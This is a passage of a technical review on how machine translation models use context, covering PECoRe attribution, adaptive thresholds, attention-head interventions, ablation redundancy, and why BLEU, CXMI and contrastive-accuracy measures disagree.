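On sentences that a model translated correctly only with context, P-CXMI and the likelihood ratio agreed well with the human labels, and KL divergence agreed as well or better. The share of attribution given to context agreed poorly with them, so that share can be high for a word even when the choice of word doesn't depend on context. This is another reason to be careful with the context shares from ALTI+, although ALTI+ is a different attribution method.

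The way the sentences were selected partly explains the good results. In each one, the marked word appears in the translation with context but not in the one without it, so its probability will usually differ between the two conditions. Any score based on that difference should detect the word.

On the full test sets, P-CXMI and the likelihood ratio did worse, especially for word choice. But the larger OpusMT model didn't need context for most of the word-choice items it got right. People had marked a word in every item as context-sensitive because a reader needs the context to choose it. If the model chose that word without using the context, a method that correctly detects this will disagree with the label and score lower.

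For the second step, the researchers first supplied the human-marked words and asked each method for the cues. All the methods found cues more easily in models trained with source context alone than in models that also wrote the target context. This is surprising, because the source-only models depended on context less often. These are the results on the 250 subtitle examples:

| Model | Context | BLEU | Right with context | Right only with context |
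|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpusMT Small | Source | 36.1 | 84% | 42% |
| OpusMT Small | Source and target | 39.1 | 81% | 59% |
| OpusMT Large | Source | 38.4 | 83% | 41% |
| OpusMT Large | Source and target | 40.3 | 83% | 58% |
| mBART-50 | Source | 33.5 | 87% | 42% |
| mBART-50 | Source and target | 37.6 | 82% | 55% |

The researchers link the result to earlier evidence that models handle long contexts badly. A source-only model also has about half as many context words to choose from, which may make the cues easier to find. Either way, one model's explanations can be more plausible than another's even though context helps its translations less.

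The researchers then ran the whole method, using KL divergence to choose the words to explain. Agreement with the human cues fell, more for pronouns than for word choice. It fell most for the best attention head. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context* (2023), the first version of the paper, reports that this head had scored highest when people supplied the words. The researchers suggest that such heads specialise in linking pronouns to nouns and don't generalise to the other kinds of context-sensitive word that the first step finds. The two gradient methods held up best overall, although their results varied a lot from sentence to sentence.

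### Errors that context caused

The researchers also ran PECoRe on Flores-101, a translation benchmark of short Wikipedia passages without labels for context. They raised the thresholds in both steps to two standard deviations above the average to see only the strongest effects.

In one passage, a "mob of market women" forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. The next sentence begins "In a carriage, they traveled back to Paris". "They" refers to the king and Madam Elizabeth, so the correct French pronoun is *ils*, the masculine form used for mixed groups. The larger OpusMT model wrote *ils* without context and the feminine *elles* with it. PECoRe flagged *elles* as context-sensitive and traced it to the market women, so the model used the previous sentence but took the gender from the wrong group. A pronoun test would have recorded the mistake without showing where it came from.

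Another passage describes a sports tournament. The games start at 10:00 am, and South Africa then has "a comfortable 26-00 win against Zambia". Without context, mBART-50 wrote that the victory was *de 26*, dropping half the score. With context, it wrote *26:00*, which looks like a time of day. PECoRe traced the colon to the earlier 10:00. Context replaced one error with another here, whereas in the first passage it made a correct translation wrong. Someone writing tests for pronouns and word choice would probably not think to check for this kind of error.

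In a third passage, mBART-50 mistranslated "reindeer" as *renards* (foxes), then repeated the mistake in the next sentence. Without context, it translated the second sentence correctly, with *rennes*. PECoRe traced the second *renards* to the first, in the model's own target context. A test that supplies a human translation of the earlier sentence can't reveal this kind of error, since the human translation wouldn't contain the first mistake. *From Insights to Impact*, Sarti's (2026) summary of his dissertation, lists occasional overreliance on target context among the weaknesses that PECoRe exposed.

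In all three passages, the translation is highly sensitive to context but doesn't benefit from it. These are illustrations, however, and the researchers don't report how often context causes such errors or how often PECoRe finds them.

A model can use the right cue and still give a wrong answer. The researchers gave Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion parameters, a made-up description of a church built in 1877 and asked how old the church was. The model answered 143 years, which they count as wrong. PECoRe traced the answer to the correct date, so the mistake was apparently in the arithmetic.

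### A threshold that moves with the sentence

PECoRe flags a word if its score is more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the average for its sentence. The experimenter therefore doesn't have to choose an absolute cutoff for KL divergence, but whether a word is flagged depends partly on the other words' scores.

Take a sentence of $n$ words in which one has a score of $a$ and the others have zero. The mean is $a/n$ and the standard deviation is $a\sqrt{n-1}/n$. The word passes the threshold if

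$$a > \frac{a}{n} + \lambda\,\frac{a\sqrt{n-1}}{n}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \sqrt{n-1} > \lambda.$$

Because the score $a$ cancels, PECoRe flags the word in a ten-word sentence at either of the thresholds the researchers used, whether context changed its probability a lot or hardly at all. In a sentence of five words or fewer, no word can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, however strong the effect.

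PECoRe can also miss context-sensitive words when a sentence has several of them, because their high scores raise the threshold. If $k$ words in a sentence of $n$ share the same high score and the rest score zero, the $k$ words exceed the threshold only if $k < n/(1+\lambda^2)$. With a threshold of two standard deviations above the mean, $k$ must be less than a fifth of the words. In a ten-word sentence, PECoRe would flag a single such word, but if there were three, it would flag none of them.

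Two worked examples published with the code for *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* show how much the threshold can vary. In both, the speaker has stolen a cow, "a beautiful animal", and then says "Sadly, we could not foresee it would disappear." The small OpusMT model translated "it" as the masculine *il*. The word had a KL divergence of 0.41, above that sentence's threshold of 0.14, so PECoRe flagged it and traced it to "cow" and "animal". The model also wrote *il* without context, so the context changed the model's probabilities but not its choice of word.

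mBART-50 translated "it" as *elle*, in agreement with *vache*, the feminine French word for cow. This time the threshold was 1.08, and the only thing above it was a curved apostrophe, with a score of 3.51. The model had used curved apostrophes in the previous French sentence and kept to that style, whereas without context it used a straight one. PECoRe didn't flag *elle*. It had probably identified a real dependence on context, but one that matters far less to a reader than the pronoun.

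Qi and colleagues compared the moving threshold with a fixed one chosen using 142 human-labeled examples. In five languages, they measured how often the method agreed with people about whether a retrieved document supported an answer. When they kept the top 5% of context words by credit, agreement was 86.7% with the fixed threshold and 83.4% with the moving one. When they kept only the top three words, agreement was 84.8% with the fixed threshold and 79.0% with the moving one. Human labels therefore helped, though the moving threshold did reasonably well without them. On longer answers in English, the method cited documents less accurately for short sentences. Citations that the models wrote themselves were also less accurate for short sentences, so the threshold may not be the cause.

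Two papers from 2026 use parts of the method for other purposes. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* runs PECoRe on Phi-3-mini, a small language model, and uses the context words' credits to select passages for answering a question. It keeps KL divergence and a threshold of one standard deviation. *The Attribution Blind Spot* computes the same KL divergence for each generated word to detect when a model answers from memory instead of from retrieved text. It summarises the values over the whole answer, for example by their mean, maximum and trend, instead of flagging individual words. This avoids the moving threshold, but it no longer shows which words depended on the text.

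### Why a plausible explanation may not be faithful

People marked only certain kinds of context-sensitive words in SCAT and DiscEvalMT, so PECoRe was right to flag some of the words counted as errors, such as French pronouns it flagged for their level of formality. Sarti and colleagues therefore regard their scores for the first step as a lower bound. They looked at examples of the disagreements but didn't count how many were correct flags, so we don't know how much higher the true scores are.

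Even with complete labels, the evaluation would measure only plausibility. In the English sentence "A report about the Impressionists has won the writing competition", a grammarian would say "has" is singular because of "report". The researchers point out that a model could rely on "A" instead, since only a singular noun can follow it. An attribution method that picked out "A" would then be faithful but score low. The same can happen with a French pronoun if the model gets the gender from *une* and the annotators marked only the noun.

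An explanation can also look right because it includes everything a person would mention. PECoRe traced the masculine *il* in the cow example to both "cow" and "animal". Both are sensible antecedents for "it", but only *animal* is masculine in French, so "cow" can't explain the gender. The size of a gradient doesn't show whether a word made *il* more or less likely.

PECoRe's first step is easier to defend as faithful to the model than its second. The first step removes the context and measures how the model's probabilities change, so a high KL divergence means that the context as a whole changed the prediction at that position. The second step only estimates which context words were responsible, and it relies on gradients and attention weights, which are flawed measures of each word's contribution.

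Qi and colleagues describe their version as faithful because it uses the model's internal computations. However, they evaluate it by its agreement with human annotators and with a second model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim. Both comparisons test plausibility. They acknowledge that the choice of attribution method can strongly affect how faithful the explanations are.

A direct test would be to change the cue and check whether the flagged word changes too. If the market women caused *elles*, replacing them with market men in both languages should bring back *ils*. If the 10:00 caused *26:00*, writing the time as "ten in the morning" should remove the colon. Qi and colleagues note that deleting every combination of context words would take far too much computation, but PECoRe usually leaves only a few candidates, so editing those would be practical.

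## Changing what attention heads look at

In nearly all current translation models, information can get from an antecedent to a pronoun only through attention heads. For each position in the text, a head computes weights over other positions that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of those positions' vectors. Each layer has several heads in parallel, so even a small translation model has more than a hundred.

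Recording attention weights gives weak evidence of what a model relies on. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) forced one head at a time to put either nearly all or almost none of a pronoun's attention on its antecedent, and measured how contrastive accuracy changed.

### How to force a head's attention

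Let $H_j$ be the raw score a head gives to position $j$ when the model is about to write the pronoun. The head turns the scores into weights by taking $\exp(H_j)$ for each position and dividing by the total. To give the antecedent's tokens, $\mathcal{X}$, a chosen share $C$ of the attention, the experimenter replaces each of their scores with

$$\tilde H = \log\left(\frac{C}{|\mathcal{X}|\,(1-C)}\sum_{k\notin\mathcal{X}}\exp(H_k)\right).$$

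If the antecedent has several tokens, they split the share equally. The scores of all other positions stay the same, so their weights stay in the same proportion to one another.

Suppose that, just before *er*, a head has a weight of 0.1 on *Vergnügungspark*, 0.6 on *Chinese* and 0.3 on the rest of the text. Setting $C$ to 0.99 cuts the last two weights to about 0.007 and 0.003. Setting it to 0.01 raises them to 0.66 and 0.33. In both cases, *Chinese* still has twice the weight of the rest of the text.

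At each position, the decoder takes one word as input and predicts the next, so the noun *Vergnügungspark* has two positions. At the first, the decoder takes *einem* as input and predicts *Vergnügungspark*. At the second, *Vergnügungspark* is the input. The researchers tested attention to both positions, as well as to the English antecedent and the English pronoun. A head that attends to the first position could be taking the gender from the article *einem*.

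### Attending, necessary and beneficial

Maka and colleagues (2026) distinguish three claims about an attention head. The head attends to the antecedent if its average weight there is high. Its attention is necessary if accuracy falls when $C$ is 0.01, and beneficial if accuracy rises when $C$ is 0.99. "Beneficial" here means that more attention would help, not that the model already benefits from its context.

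The 2024 study sorts heads by the same three properties:

| Attends | Falls at 0.01 | Rises at 0.99 | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses the head and could use it more |
| Yes | Yes | No | The head already helps as much as it can |
| Yes | No | Yes | The head attends too little on some items, and other heads support the rest |
| Yes | No | No | The head matters for something other than choosing the pronoun |
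| No | No | Yes | The model underuses the head |
| No | No | No | The head is irrelevant to this relation |

They disregard drops in accuracy when they force a head to give the antecedent an attention weight of 0.99. This leaves only 1% of the head's attention for everything else, so accuracy may drop because the head has lost another word needed for the translation.

### Pronouns in two translation models

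The 2024 study used OPUS-MT, an English-German model with 144 attention heads, and a small version of the multilingual NLLB-200, with 576. The researchers fine-tuned both on TED talks as concatenation models. OPUS-MT received at most one or at most three previous sentences in each language, and NLLB-200 at most one. Before any intervention, contrastive accuracy was 78 to 79% on ContraPro, and NLLB-200 scored 92% on the French pronoun test.

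The heads that affected accuracy most were in the decoder, where the pronoun's position can attend to the target context. Blocking one head in OPUS-MT's last layer from attending to the antecedent lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and forcing it to attend to the antecedent raised accuracy by more than 5. This is stronger evidence than a high attention share that the model relies on the right context, because the text stayed the same and only one head's attention to the antecedent changed. However, the target context was a human translation, and the head might matter less when the context is the model's own translation.

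A head's average attention was a poor guide to whether changing it would affect accuracy. In OPUS-MT, six heads stood out for attending from the German pronoun to the English one, but only two of them affected accuracy. On the French test, several NLLB-200 encoder heads attended from the English pronoun to its antecedent, but changing them made no difference. Some decoder heads that hardly attended to the antecedent raised NLLB-200's German accuracy by two or three points when forced to attend to it.

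The researchers also forced pairs of helpful heads to attend to the antecedent at the same time, to see how much their gains overlapped. For example, if two heads add 3 and 2 points separately but 4.2 together, the overlap is 0.8 out of 5, or 16%. The overlap was below 30% for every pair they report, and mostly below 20% in German. They conclude that redundancy among the heads is limited.

### Teaching a head to find the antecedent

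A gain from forcing a head to attend to the antecedent shows that the model would choose the right pronoun more often if the head found the antecedent itself. The model may still be unable to find it, because the experimenter has pointed it out.

Mąka and colleagues therefore trained selected OPUS-MT heads to reproduce the forced pattern by themselves. They updated only the parameters that determine one head's attention scores, using 8,347 pronoun examples from TED talks, and then tested the model without forcing. These are the ContraPro results for the last-layer head described above:

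| Model | Original | Forced | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context (same-sentence antecedents only) | 81.5% | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| One previous sentence | 78.4% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| Three previous sentences | 79.1% | 86.3% | 82.0% |

BLEU on TED talks changed by at most 0.1. Tuning kept most of the gain in the first two models but only 3.0 of 7.2 points in the third. The researchers suggest that the training data had too few distant antecedents, or that the vectors reaching the head didn't contain enough information to identify the right noun.

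### Using gradients to choose which heads to force

Forcing every head takes a lot of compute in a large language model. EuroLLM-9B has 1,344 heads, so testing ten relations for each would have taken 13,440 runs through ContraPro, or about 5,800 GPU hours. Maka and colleagues instead used gradients to choose the most promising combinations of head and relation, and forced only those.

The gradients come from a max-margin loss, which compares the probability of the correct word with that of the most probable wrong one:

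$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\ \mu - p(\text{correct}) + \max_i p(\text{wrong}_i)\right).$$

The researchers set the margin $\mu$ to zero. If the model gives *er*, the correct pronoun, a probability of 0.3 and *sie* 0.5, the loss is 0.2. If it prefers *er*, the loss is zero. The gradient with respect to an attention weight estimates how much the loss would fall if the head attended slightly more to the antecedent. Averaging this estimate over the test set gives a ranking of the heads. Forcing only the top 3% of heads takes about 175 GPU hours for EuroLLM-9B, about 97% less than forcing every head.

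The loss needs to compare the correct word with wrong ones, because a head can make *er* more likely without favouring it over *sie*. For EuroLLM 1.7B, the researchers forced every head and checked how well the gradients of different losses would have picked out the helpful ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The max-margin loss, which makes this comparison, scored 0.54, while a loss based only on the correct pronoun's probability scored 0.005.

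Because these gradients can change sign on single examples, the ranking works only for averages and can't explain one particular translation.

### Fifty combinations of model, language and phenomenon

The saving let the researchers test 50 combinations of model, language and phenomenon. The models were Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and two sizes of EuroLLM, translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. The phenomena were gender, formality, verbs that English omits, and noun endings that depend on an omitted verb (inflection).

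Some heads improved accuracy on several phenomena and in several languages. The heads that helped with omitted verbs were largely the same across languages, but those that helped with gender overlapped much less. The researchers link this to their earlier finding that training on one phenomenon seldom improves another.

The researchers found no significant gains for formality or inflection. The method needs marked cues, and the data for these two phenomena didn't include any, so they could test only attention from the translated word to its English counterpart. The lack of a significant gain therefore doesn't show that no head matters for formality. High baseline accuracy may have left little room for improvement in some cases, such as Polish inflection, where EuroLLM 1.7B already scored 94%, but it can't explain the result for Polish formality, where the same model scored 70%.

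The researchers also tuned three heads of EuroLLM 1.7B, one of them in two ways, with one previous sentence as context. Before tuning, the model's BLEU was 21.41 and its contrastive accuracy on ContraPro was 83.14%, far above the generative accuracy of about 30% that Mohammed and Niculae measured for EuroLLM-9B in German.

| Head | Attends from the German pronoun to | Forced | Tuned | BLEU after tuning |
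|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, head 4 | German antecedent, where the model reads it | +2.84 | +2.72 | 21.33 |
| Layer 18, head 6 | German antecedent, where the model reads it | +3.00 | +2.25 | 21.19 |
| Layer 18, head 6 | German antecedent, where the model predicts it | +2.64 | +1.95 | 20.90 |
| Layer 21, head 15 | English pronoun | +3.58 | +1.00 | 21.39 |

COMET barely changed, and BLEU fell noticeably only in the third row, by 0.5. The largest gain from forcing came from attention to the English pronoun, not to an antecedent. By layer 21, the vector at *it* may already include information that earlier layers collected from the antecedent. If so, a score that counts only direct attention from *er* to the park would miss the information that reaches *er* through *it*.

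These results are better evidence of how the models could improve than of how they already use context. The survey forced heads only towards the cue, which tests whether more attention would help, not whether the existing attention is necessary. The loss is also zero on every item the model already gets right, so those items contribute nothing to the ranking.

### Heads that attend to the cue without affecting accuracy

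Many heads in the 2026 study had high average attention to a relation, but forcing them to attend to it more brought no improvement. For EuroLLM 1.7B on ContraPro, with five previous sentences as context, the correlation between a head's average attention and the change in accuracy from forcing the head to attend more was only 0.05, and the rank correlation was 0.18.

One explanation is that these heads already attend as much as is useful. In that case, lowering their attention should reduce accuracy, and raising it should have no effect. The researchers tested this by varying $C$ from 0.01 to 0.99 on two EuroLLM 1.7B heads. One attends from the translated pronoun to the English pronoun, and the other from a translated verb to its cue in the target context. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either direction, so the heads' attention to these words was neither necessary nor beneficial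 on this test.

The researchers suspect redundancy, since other heads attend to the same words and could supply the same information. They didn't suppress several heads at once to test this. The 2024 study found little overlap between the gains from helpful heads, but that doesn't rule out redundancy because the study didn't measure whether one head could replace another.

Some of these heads may instead affect translation in ways the test can't detect. Every option in ContraPro is a pronoun, so a head that makes the model more likely to write a pronoun at all would have no effect on the score. Small effects can also go unnoticed, because the researchers compared changes in accuracy with the unmodified model's 99% confidence interval. For EuroLLM 1.7B on ContraPro, that interval was ±0.8 points, or about 96 of the 12,000 items.

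Whichever explanation is right, a high attention score isn't enough to show that a model relies on a word. This also applies to the attention-based method in PECoRe that chooses the head agreeing best with human labels, because that head may attend to the right cue while the translation depends on other heads.

### When removing one part changes nothing

Suppose two heads each bring the antecedent's gender to the pronoun, and accuracy is 85% with one or both heads but 60% with neither. Suppressing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although suppressing both lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points.

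*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls this overdetermination and argues that it leads interpretability research to miss causes systematically. The usual test counts something as a cause only if the effect disappears without it, so when two causes are each sufficient, neither passes. Deleting single words has the same weakness when both the English and the German context reveal the antecedent.

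Removing attention heads one at a time can understate how much a translation model depends on them as a group. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed each of the 96 encoder heads of an English-French model in turn. Only eight removals changed BLEU significantly, and four of those raised it. But when they removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with the least important, BLEU held up until about 20% were gone and then dropped sharply.

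Some heads are dispensable, though. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-Russian model with a loss of only 0.15 BLEU. They used trainable gates to select the heads, and heads with specialised roles were removed last.

Removing part of a network can also have little effect because the rest compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later attention layer appears to take over when an earlier one is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that this compensation occurs across model sizes and families but is incomplete.

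Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already opposing the removed part before its removal, rather than switching on afterward. They tested language models on judging statements true or false, and varied the signal from one or two important neurons per model. Of 81 later components that this signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed it roughly in proportion to its strength.

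If translation models work the same way, a head might add 3 to the score of *er* while a later component subtracts 2 in response. Removing the head would then lower the score by only 1. That is the correct net effect, but it understates how much information about the antecedent passes through the head.

Removing the whole context is a better test of whether a model ignores it than suppressing one attention head. If suppressing one head doesn't change the scores, the model could easily have gotten the missing information from elsewhere in the context. Mohammed and Niculae replaced all of their multi-encoder model's context with random tokens, and its scores stayed the same. Redundancy within the context can't explain that result, because none of the original context was left.

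Removing a group of heads is a compromise between the two. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) did this for sentence-level translation with large language models. They identified heads that carry information about the target language and others that carry the meaning of the source sentence. When they activated about 1% of heads from each group, a model translated about as well without instructions as with them. Switching off the identified heads damaged translation far more than switching off the same number of random heads.

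A similar experiment could test the redundancy explanation for pronouns. It would simultaneously set $C$ to 0.01 in all the heads that attend to the antecedent, and compare the fall in accuracy with the fall from changing an equal number of random heads in the same way. If accuracy fell much further than the effects of changing each head separately would predict, the heads had been compensating for one another. If it stayed the same, their attention to the antecedent probably does not affect the choice of pronoun.

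## Where the measures disagree about the same models

Mohammed and Niculae (2024) ran several kinds of test on the same small models, so we can compare the tests. The table shows their English-German results. The sentence-level model appears twice, once translating single sentences, as it was trained to do, and once with the five previous sentences joined to its input. Accuracy without context is in brackets.

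| Model | BLEU, correct minus random context | CXMI, correct / random | Antecedent share | Contrastive accuracy | Pronoun F1, TED / ContraPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level | – | – | 0% | 42% | 62 / 39 |
| Sentence-level with context | 1.0 | −2.100 / −2.980 | 1.69% | 47% | 38 / 45 |
| Concatenation | 3.1 | +0.014 / −0.320 | 2.86% | 58% (45%) | 60 / 48 |
| Multi-encoder | 0.0 | −0.002 / −0.002 | 0.07% | 43% (43%) | 61 / 40 |

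The BLEU and CXMI figures come from TED talks, and the antecedent shares and contrastive accuracies come from ContraPro. The last column uses MuDA to tag context-dependent words in the reference and in the model's translation. F1 combines recall (the share of the reference's tagged pronouns that the model produced) and precision (the share of the model's tagged pronouns that match the reference).

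With correct context, the multi-encoder model has the highest BLEU, 23.7 against 23.3 for the concatenation model, but it appears to benefit from context on hardly any other measure. The sentence-level model with context has by far the worst BLEU and CXMI but ranks second on antecedent share, contrastive accuracy and ContraPro F1.

### What each measure averages over

Context raised the concatenation model's pronoun accuracy by 13 points without raising its BLEU. The original ContraPro experiments showed a similar disagreement. According to *Context in Neural Machine Translation*, context-aware models gained up to 20 points in pronoun accuracy, while BLEU improved only marginally.

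CXMI averages over every word too, so it has the same problem. The values in the table are probably averages per token, since a loss of 3 nats over a whole sentence would be too small for translations that became nearly gibberish. On that reading, +0.014 means that correct context made a typical token 1.4% more likely. MuDA tagged 180 pronouns among the 40,877 tokens of the German TED set. If context tripled the probability of each one and changed nothing else, CXMI would be only

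$$\frac{180}{40{,}877}\times\ln 3 \approx 0.005.$$

The tagged pronouns could account for the whole 0.014 gain only if context made them 24 times as likely. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from small changes in the probabilities of other words, and it is weak evidence of how context affects pronouns.

Mohammed and Niculae compare only the sign of CXMI across models, because models with different numbers of parameters learn different probabilities. But the sign can mislead when the value is close to zero. The multi-encoder model's CXMI with correct context is −0.002 in German and +0.002 in French, which would mean that context harms the German model and helps the French one. In each language, CXMI was the same with random tokens as context, so its sign doesn't show whether the model uses the content of its context.

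The sentence-level model with context is the most extreme case. Its BLEU fell from 23.2 to 3.5, while its contrastive accuracy rose from 42% to 47%. In French, accuracy rose from 76% to 81%. Contrastive accuracy can miss such a collapse because it depends only on the difference between two versions of a sentence. Suppose they have the pronouns $a$ and $b$ at position $k$ and are otherwise identical. Then

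$$\log\frac{P(y^a)}{P(y^b)} = \log\frac{q(a\mid y_{<k})}{q(b\mid y_{<k})} + \sum_{t>k}\log\frac{q(y_t\mid y^a_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y^b_{<t})},$$

where every probability also depends on the source and the context. The words before the pronoun cancel out, however improbable the model finds them. Giving *er* a probability of 0.0003 and *sie* 0.0002 is as good as giving them 0.6 and 0.4. Force-decoding also supplies the correct earlier words, so the model never has to continue from its own broken output.

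The model may have learned the link between noun and pronoun from sentences that contain both. If so, it would process joined context as one very long sentence.

The model's pronoun F1 also depends on the text. With context, it fell from 62 to 38 on TED talks but rose from 39 to 45 on ContraPro, where the model also had to write its own translations. Length probably explains part of the difference. German sentences average 18 tokens in the TED set and 8.5 in ContraPro, so six joined sentences come to about 108 tokens for TED and 51 for ContraPro. The ContraPro length is closer to that of the model's training inputs.

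For French, Mohammed and Niculae plot antecedent share against ContraPro F1 and describe a trade-off between two models. The concatenation model has an antecedent share of 2.59% and an F1 of 49, while the sentence-level model with context has a share of 3.57% and an F1 of 48. They treat the two measures as complementary. But neither measure shows that the second model's BLEU on talks is 9.4, and its antecedent share is hard to interpret without the length baseline.

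### Scoring several sentences at once

Sentence-level metrics barely register a wrong pronoun. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) tested whether metrics do better when they receive several sentences. The researchers damaged translations in controlled ways and counted how often each metric scored the undamaged version higher. The translations, from English into French, Spanish and German, came from a strong system and a weak one. Each metric scored overlapping windows of one, three, six or nine sentences, and the researchers averaged the scores over the document.

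Some of the edits were meant to damage consistency between sentences while leaving each sentence acceptable by itself. One replaced a repeated word with a synonym. COMET scored the original higher 64% of the time with one-sentence windows and 56% with nine-sentence windows. For CometKiwi, a related metric that uses no reference translation, the figure rose from 38% to 58% over the same change in window size. Chance is 50%.

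BERTScore, which compares word vectors from the translation and the reference, scored 79% at both lengths. A metric could detect the edit by matching words in a single sentence, without measuring consistency, because the original word appeared in the reference in 56% of cases and its replacement in fewer than 5%.

Longer windows did help MetricX-24, another learned metric. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 74% on inconsistent verb tenses and from about 50% to 62% on altered conjunctions. But extra sentences can also make an obvious error harder to detect. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to find mistakes, detected a missing sentence 93% of the time with windows of three sentences and 75% with nine. Longer windows also raised the rate at which COMET penalised a harmless edit, splitting one sentence into two, from 76% to 89%. Dahan and colleagues recommend windows of about three sentences,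 but conclude that no metric they tested really captures coherence across a document.

Kim and colleagues' Korean experiment with documents mixed from several systems supports the same conclusion. The metrics with the largest differences between mixed and consistent documents were document-level ones, and these gave the mixed documents better scores. Giving a metric more text is therefore not a reliable way to detect a benefit that sentence-level scores miss.

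Dahan and colleagues also prepared a pronoun test, but their pipeline produced usable examples in at most 24 documents across the three languages. They left the test out of the evaluation.

### How the test set can decide the verdict

A similar shortage affects the comparison on TED talks. These are the pronoun F1 scores of the three models in their intended use, along with the number of pronouns MuDA tagged:

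| Test set | Tagged pronouns | Share of tokens | Sentence-level | Concatenation | Multi-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, TED | 180 | 0.4% | 62 | 60 | 61 |
| German, ContraPro | 14,477 | 2.4% | 39 | 48 | 40 |
| French, TED | 311 | 1.2% | 70 | 67 | 70 |
| French, ContraPro | 22,810 | 2.6% | 44 | 49 | 44 |

On talks, the concatenation model is slightly worse than the other two. On ContraPro, it is clearly better. Mohammed and Niculae attribute the difference to how many context-dependent words each set contains. They offer this as a qualification to *When Does Translation Require Context?*, whose MuDA tests on TED talks found only marginal gains for common context-aware models. (In the same tests, the commercial system DeepL did better when it received whole documents than when it received single sentences.)

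A low density of tagged words dilutes BLEU and CXMI but not F1, because F1 ignores untagged words. But it leaves few pronouns to score here. The two-point gap between the sentence-level and concatenation models on German talks amounts to about four pronouns, while the nine-point gap on ContraPro amounts to about 1,300.

The test sets also contain different mixes of pronouns. Defaulting to *es* is wrong for most ContraPro items but right more often in ordinary text, which is probably why the sentence-level model scores 62 on talks and only 39 on ContraPro. A model that uses context therefore has less room to improve on the sentence-level score for talks.

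Words tagged for lexical cohesion make up only 0.01% of ContraPro's tokens, compared with 1.4% of the German TED tokens, presumably because speakers repeat their key terms and subtitles contain short, unrelated extracts. Words tagged for formality are about equally common in both sets. Neither phenomenon consistently distinguished the models. On French talks, formality F1 was 71 for the sentence-level model, 75 for the concatenation model and 74 for the multi-encoder model. The multi-encoder model translated just as well with random tokens as context, so its three-point lead over the sentence-level model is unlikely to come from the content of the context.

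### A gain that may come from a minority of sentences

Averaging over sentences can hide effects, just as averaging over words can. In *Investigating Contextual Influence in Document-Level Translation*, Nayak, Haque and colleagues (2022) compared a hierarchical attention network with a sentence-level model on translation into English. The network attends first to the words within each of the three previous sentences, then to those sentences as wholes. They then shuffled the test sentences five times, so that the network translated the same sentences with different neighbours. The last column shows the share of the BLEU gain that remained after shuffling.

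| Source language | Sentence-level | Original order | Shuffled | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 31.78 | 33.27 | 33.11 | 89% |
| Spanish | 36.19 | 39.08 | 38.62 | 84% |
| Chinese | 15.60 | 18.14 | 16.86 | 50% |

For Hindi and Spanish, most of the gain didn't depend on having the right neighbours. For Chinese, half of it did.

Nayak and colleagues shuffled the test sets fifty times and measured how much each sentence's score varied. Scores varied significantly between shuffles for 14 to 17% of the sentences, while 58 to 64% kept the same translation or the same quality. They called a sentence context-sensitive if its variance was above the confidence interval for the average sentence, and context-insensitive if it was below. On the context-sensitive Spanish sentences, BLEU ranged from 30.4 in the worst shuffle to 39.2 in the best. On the insensitive ones, it stayed between 40.0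 and 40.7.

They conclude that the context-sensitive sentences account for the model's advantage over the sentence-level model. This is plausible and would explain a small average gain, because improving a sixth of the sentences by six points would add only about one point overall. But high variance across shuffles doesn't establish that the true context helped. In one of their Hindi examples, a doctor was "not examined as a witness" after one shuffle and "not questioned as a witness" after another, a difference that hardly counts as an error. In a Spanish example, one shuffle turned a sentence about Yo-Yo Ma and Beethoven into an unrelated one about a man named Nathaniel who was denied treatment. The scores for the context-sensitive group also come only from shuffled documents. Comparing each group's BLEU in the original order with the sentence-level model's BLEU on the same sentences would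 show where the gain arose.

### Two very different scores for EuroLLM

The largest disagreement is between two studies that used the same kind of test. On German ContraPro, Mohammed and Niculae (2025) measured a contrastive accuracy of 51.4% for EuroLLM-9B with context. Maka and colleagues measured 87.8% for a later release of the 9B model and 84.8% for the much smaller EuroLLM 1.7B. The difference in size therefore can't explain the gap. These are the other differences between the two 9B experiments:

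| | Lower score (51.4%) | Higher score (87.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | EuroLLM-9B-Inst | EuroLLM-9B-Instruct-2512 |
| Context | Five previous sentence pairs | Five previous sentences in each language |
| Prompt | Alternating English and German lines, with no instruction | The model's recommended system prompt, with the sentences grouped by language |
| Items | Antecedent one to five sentences back | All 12,000 |

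The two studies used effectively the same amount of context, and the amount matters little. EuroLLM 1.7B scored 83.1% with one previous sentence, 1.7 points less than with five. Both studies scored the items in the usual way.

The choice of items explains more of the difference, but not all of it. Mohammed and Niculae left out the 2,400 items with the antecedent in the same sentence and about 118 where it is more than five sentences back. If EuroLLM-9B had got all of these right, its score would have risen from 51% to about 62%. Even if the later release got all of them right, it must have scored about 85% on the rest.

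The remaining possible explanations are the release, the prompt and the details of the scoring. The newer release may be better, but the 1.7B model's result makes it unlikely that this explains most of the gap. Several figures in the 2025 study suggest a problem with the prompt or the scoring. EuroLLM's COMET score on ContraPro dropped sharply when the model received context, which didn't happen on talks, and its German contrastive accuracy was higher without context, at 54.7%.

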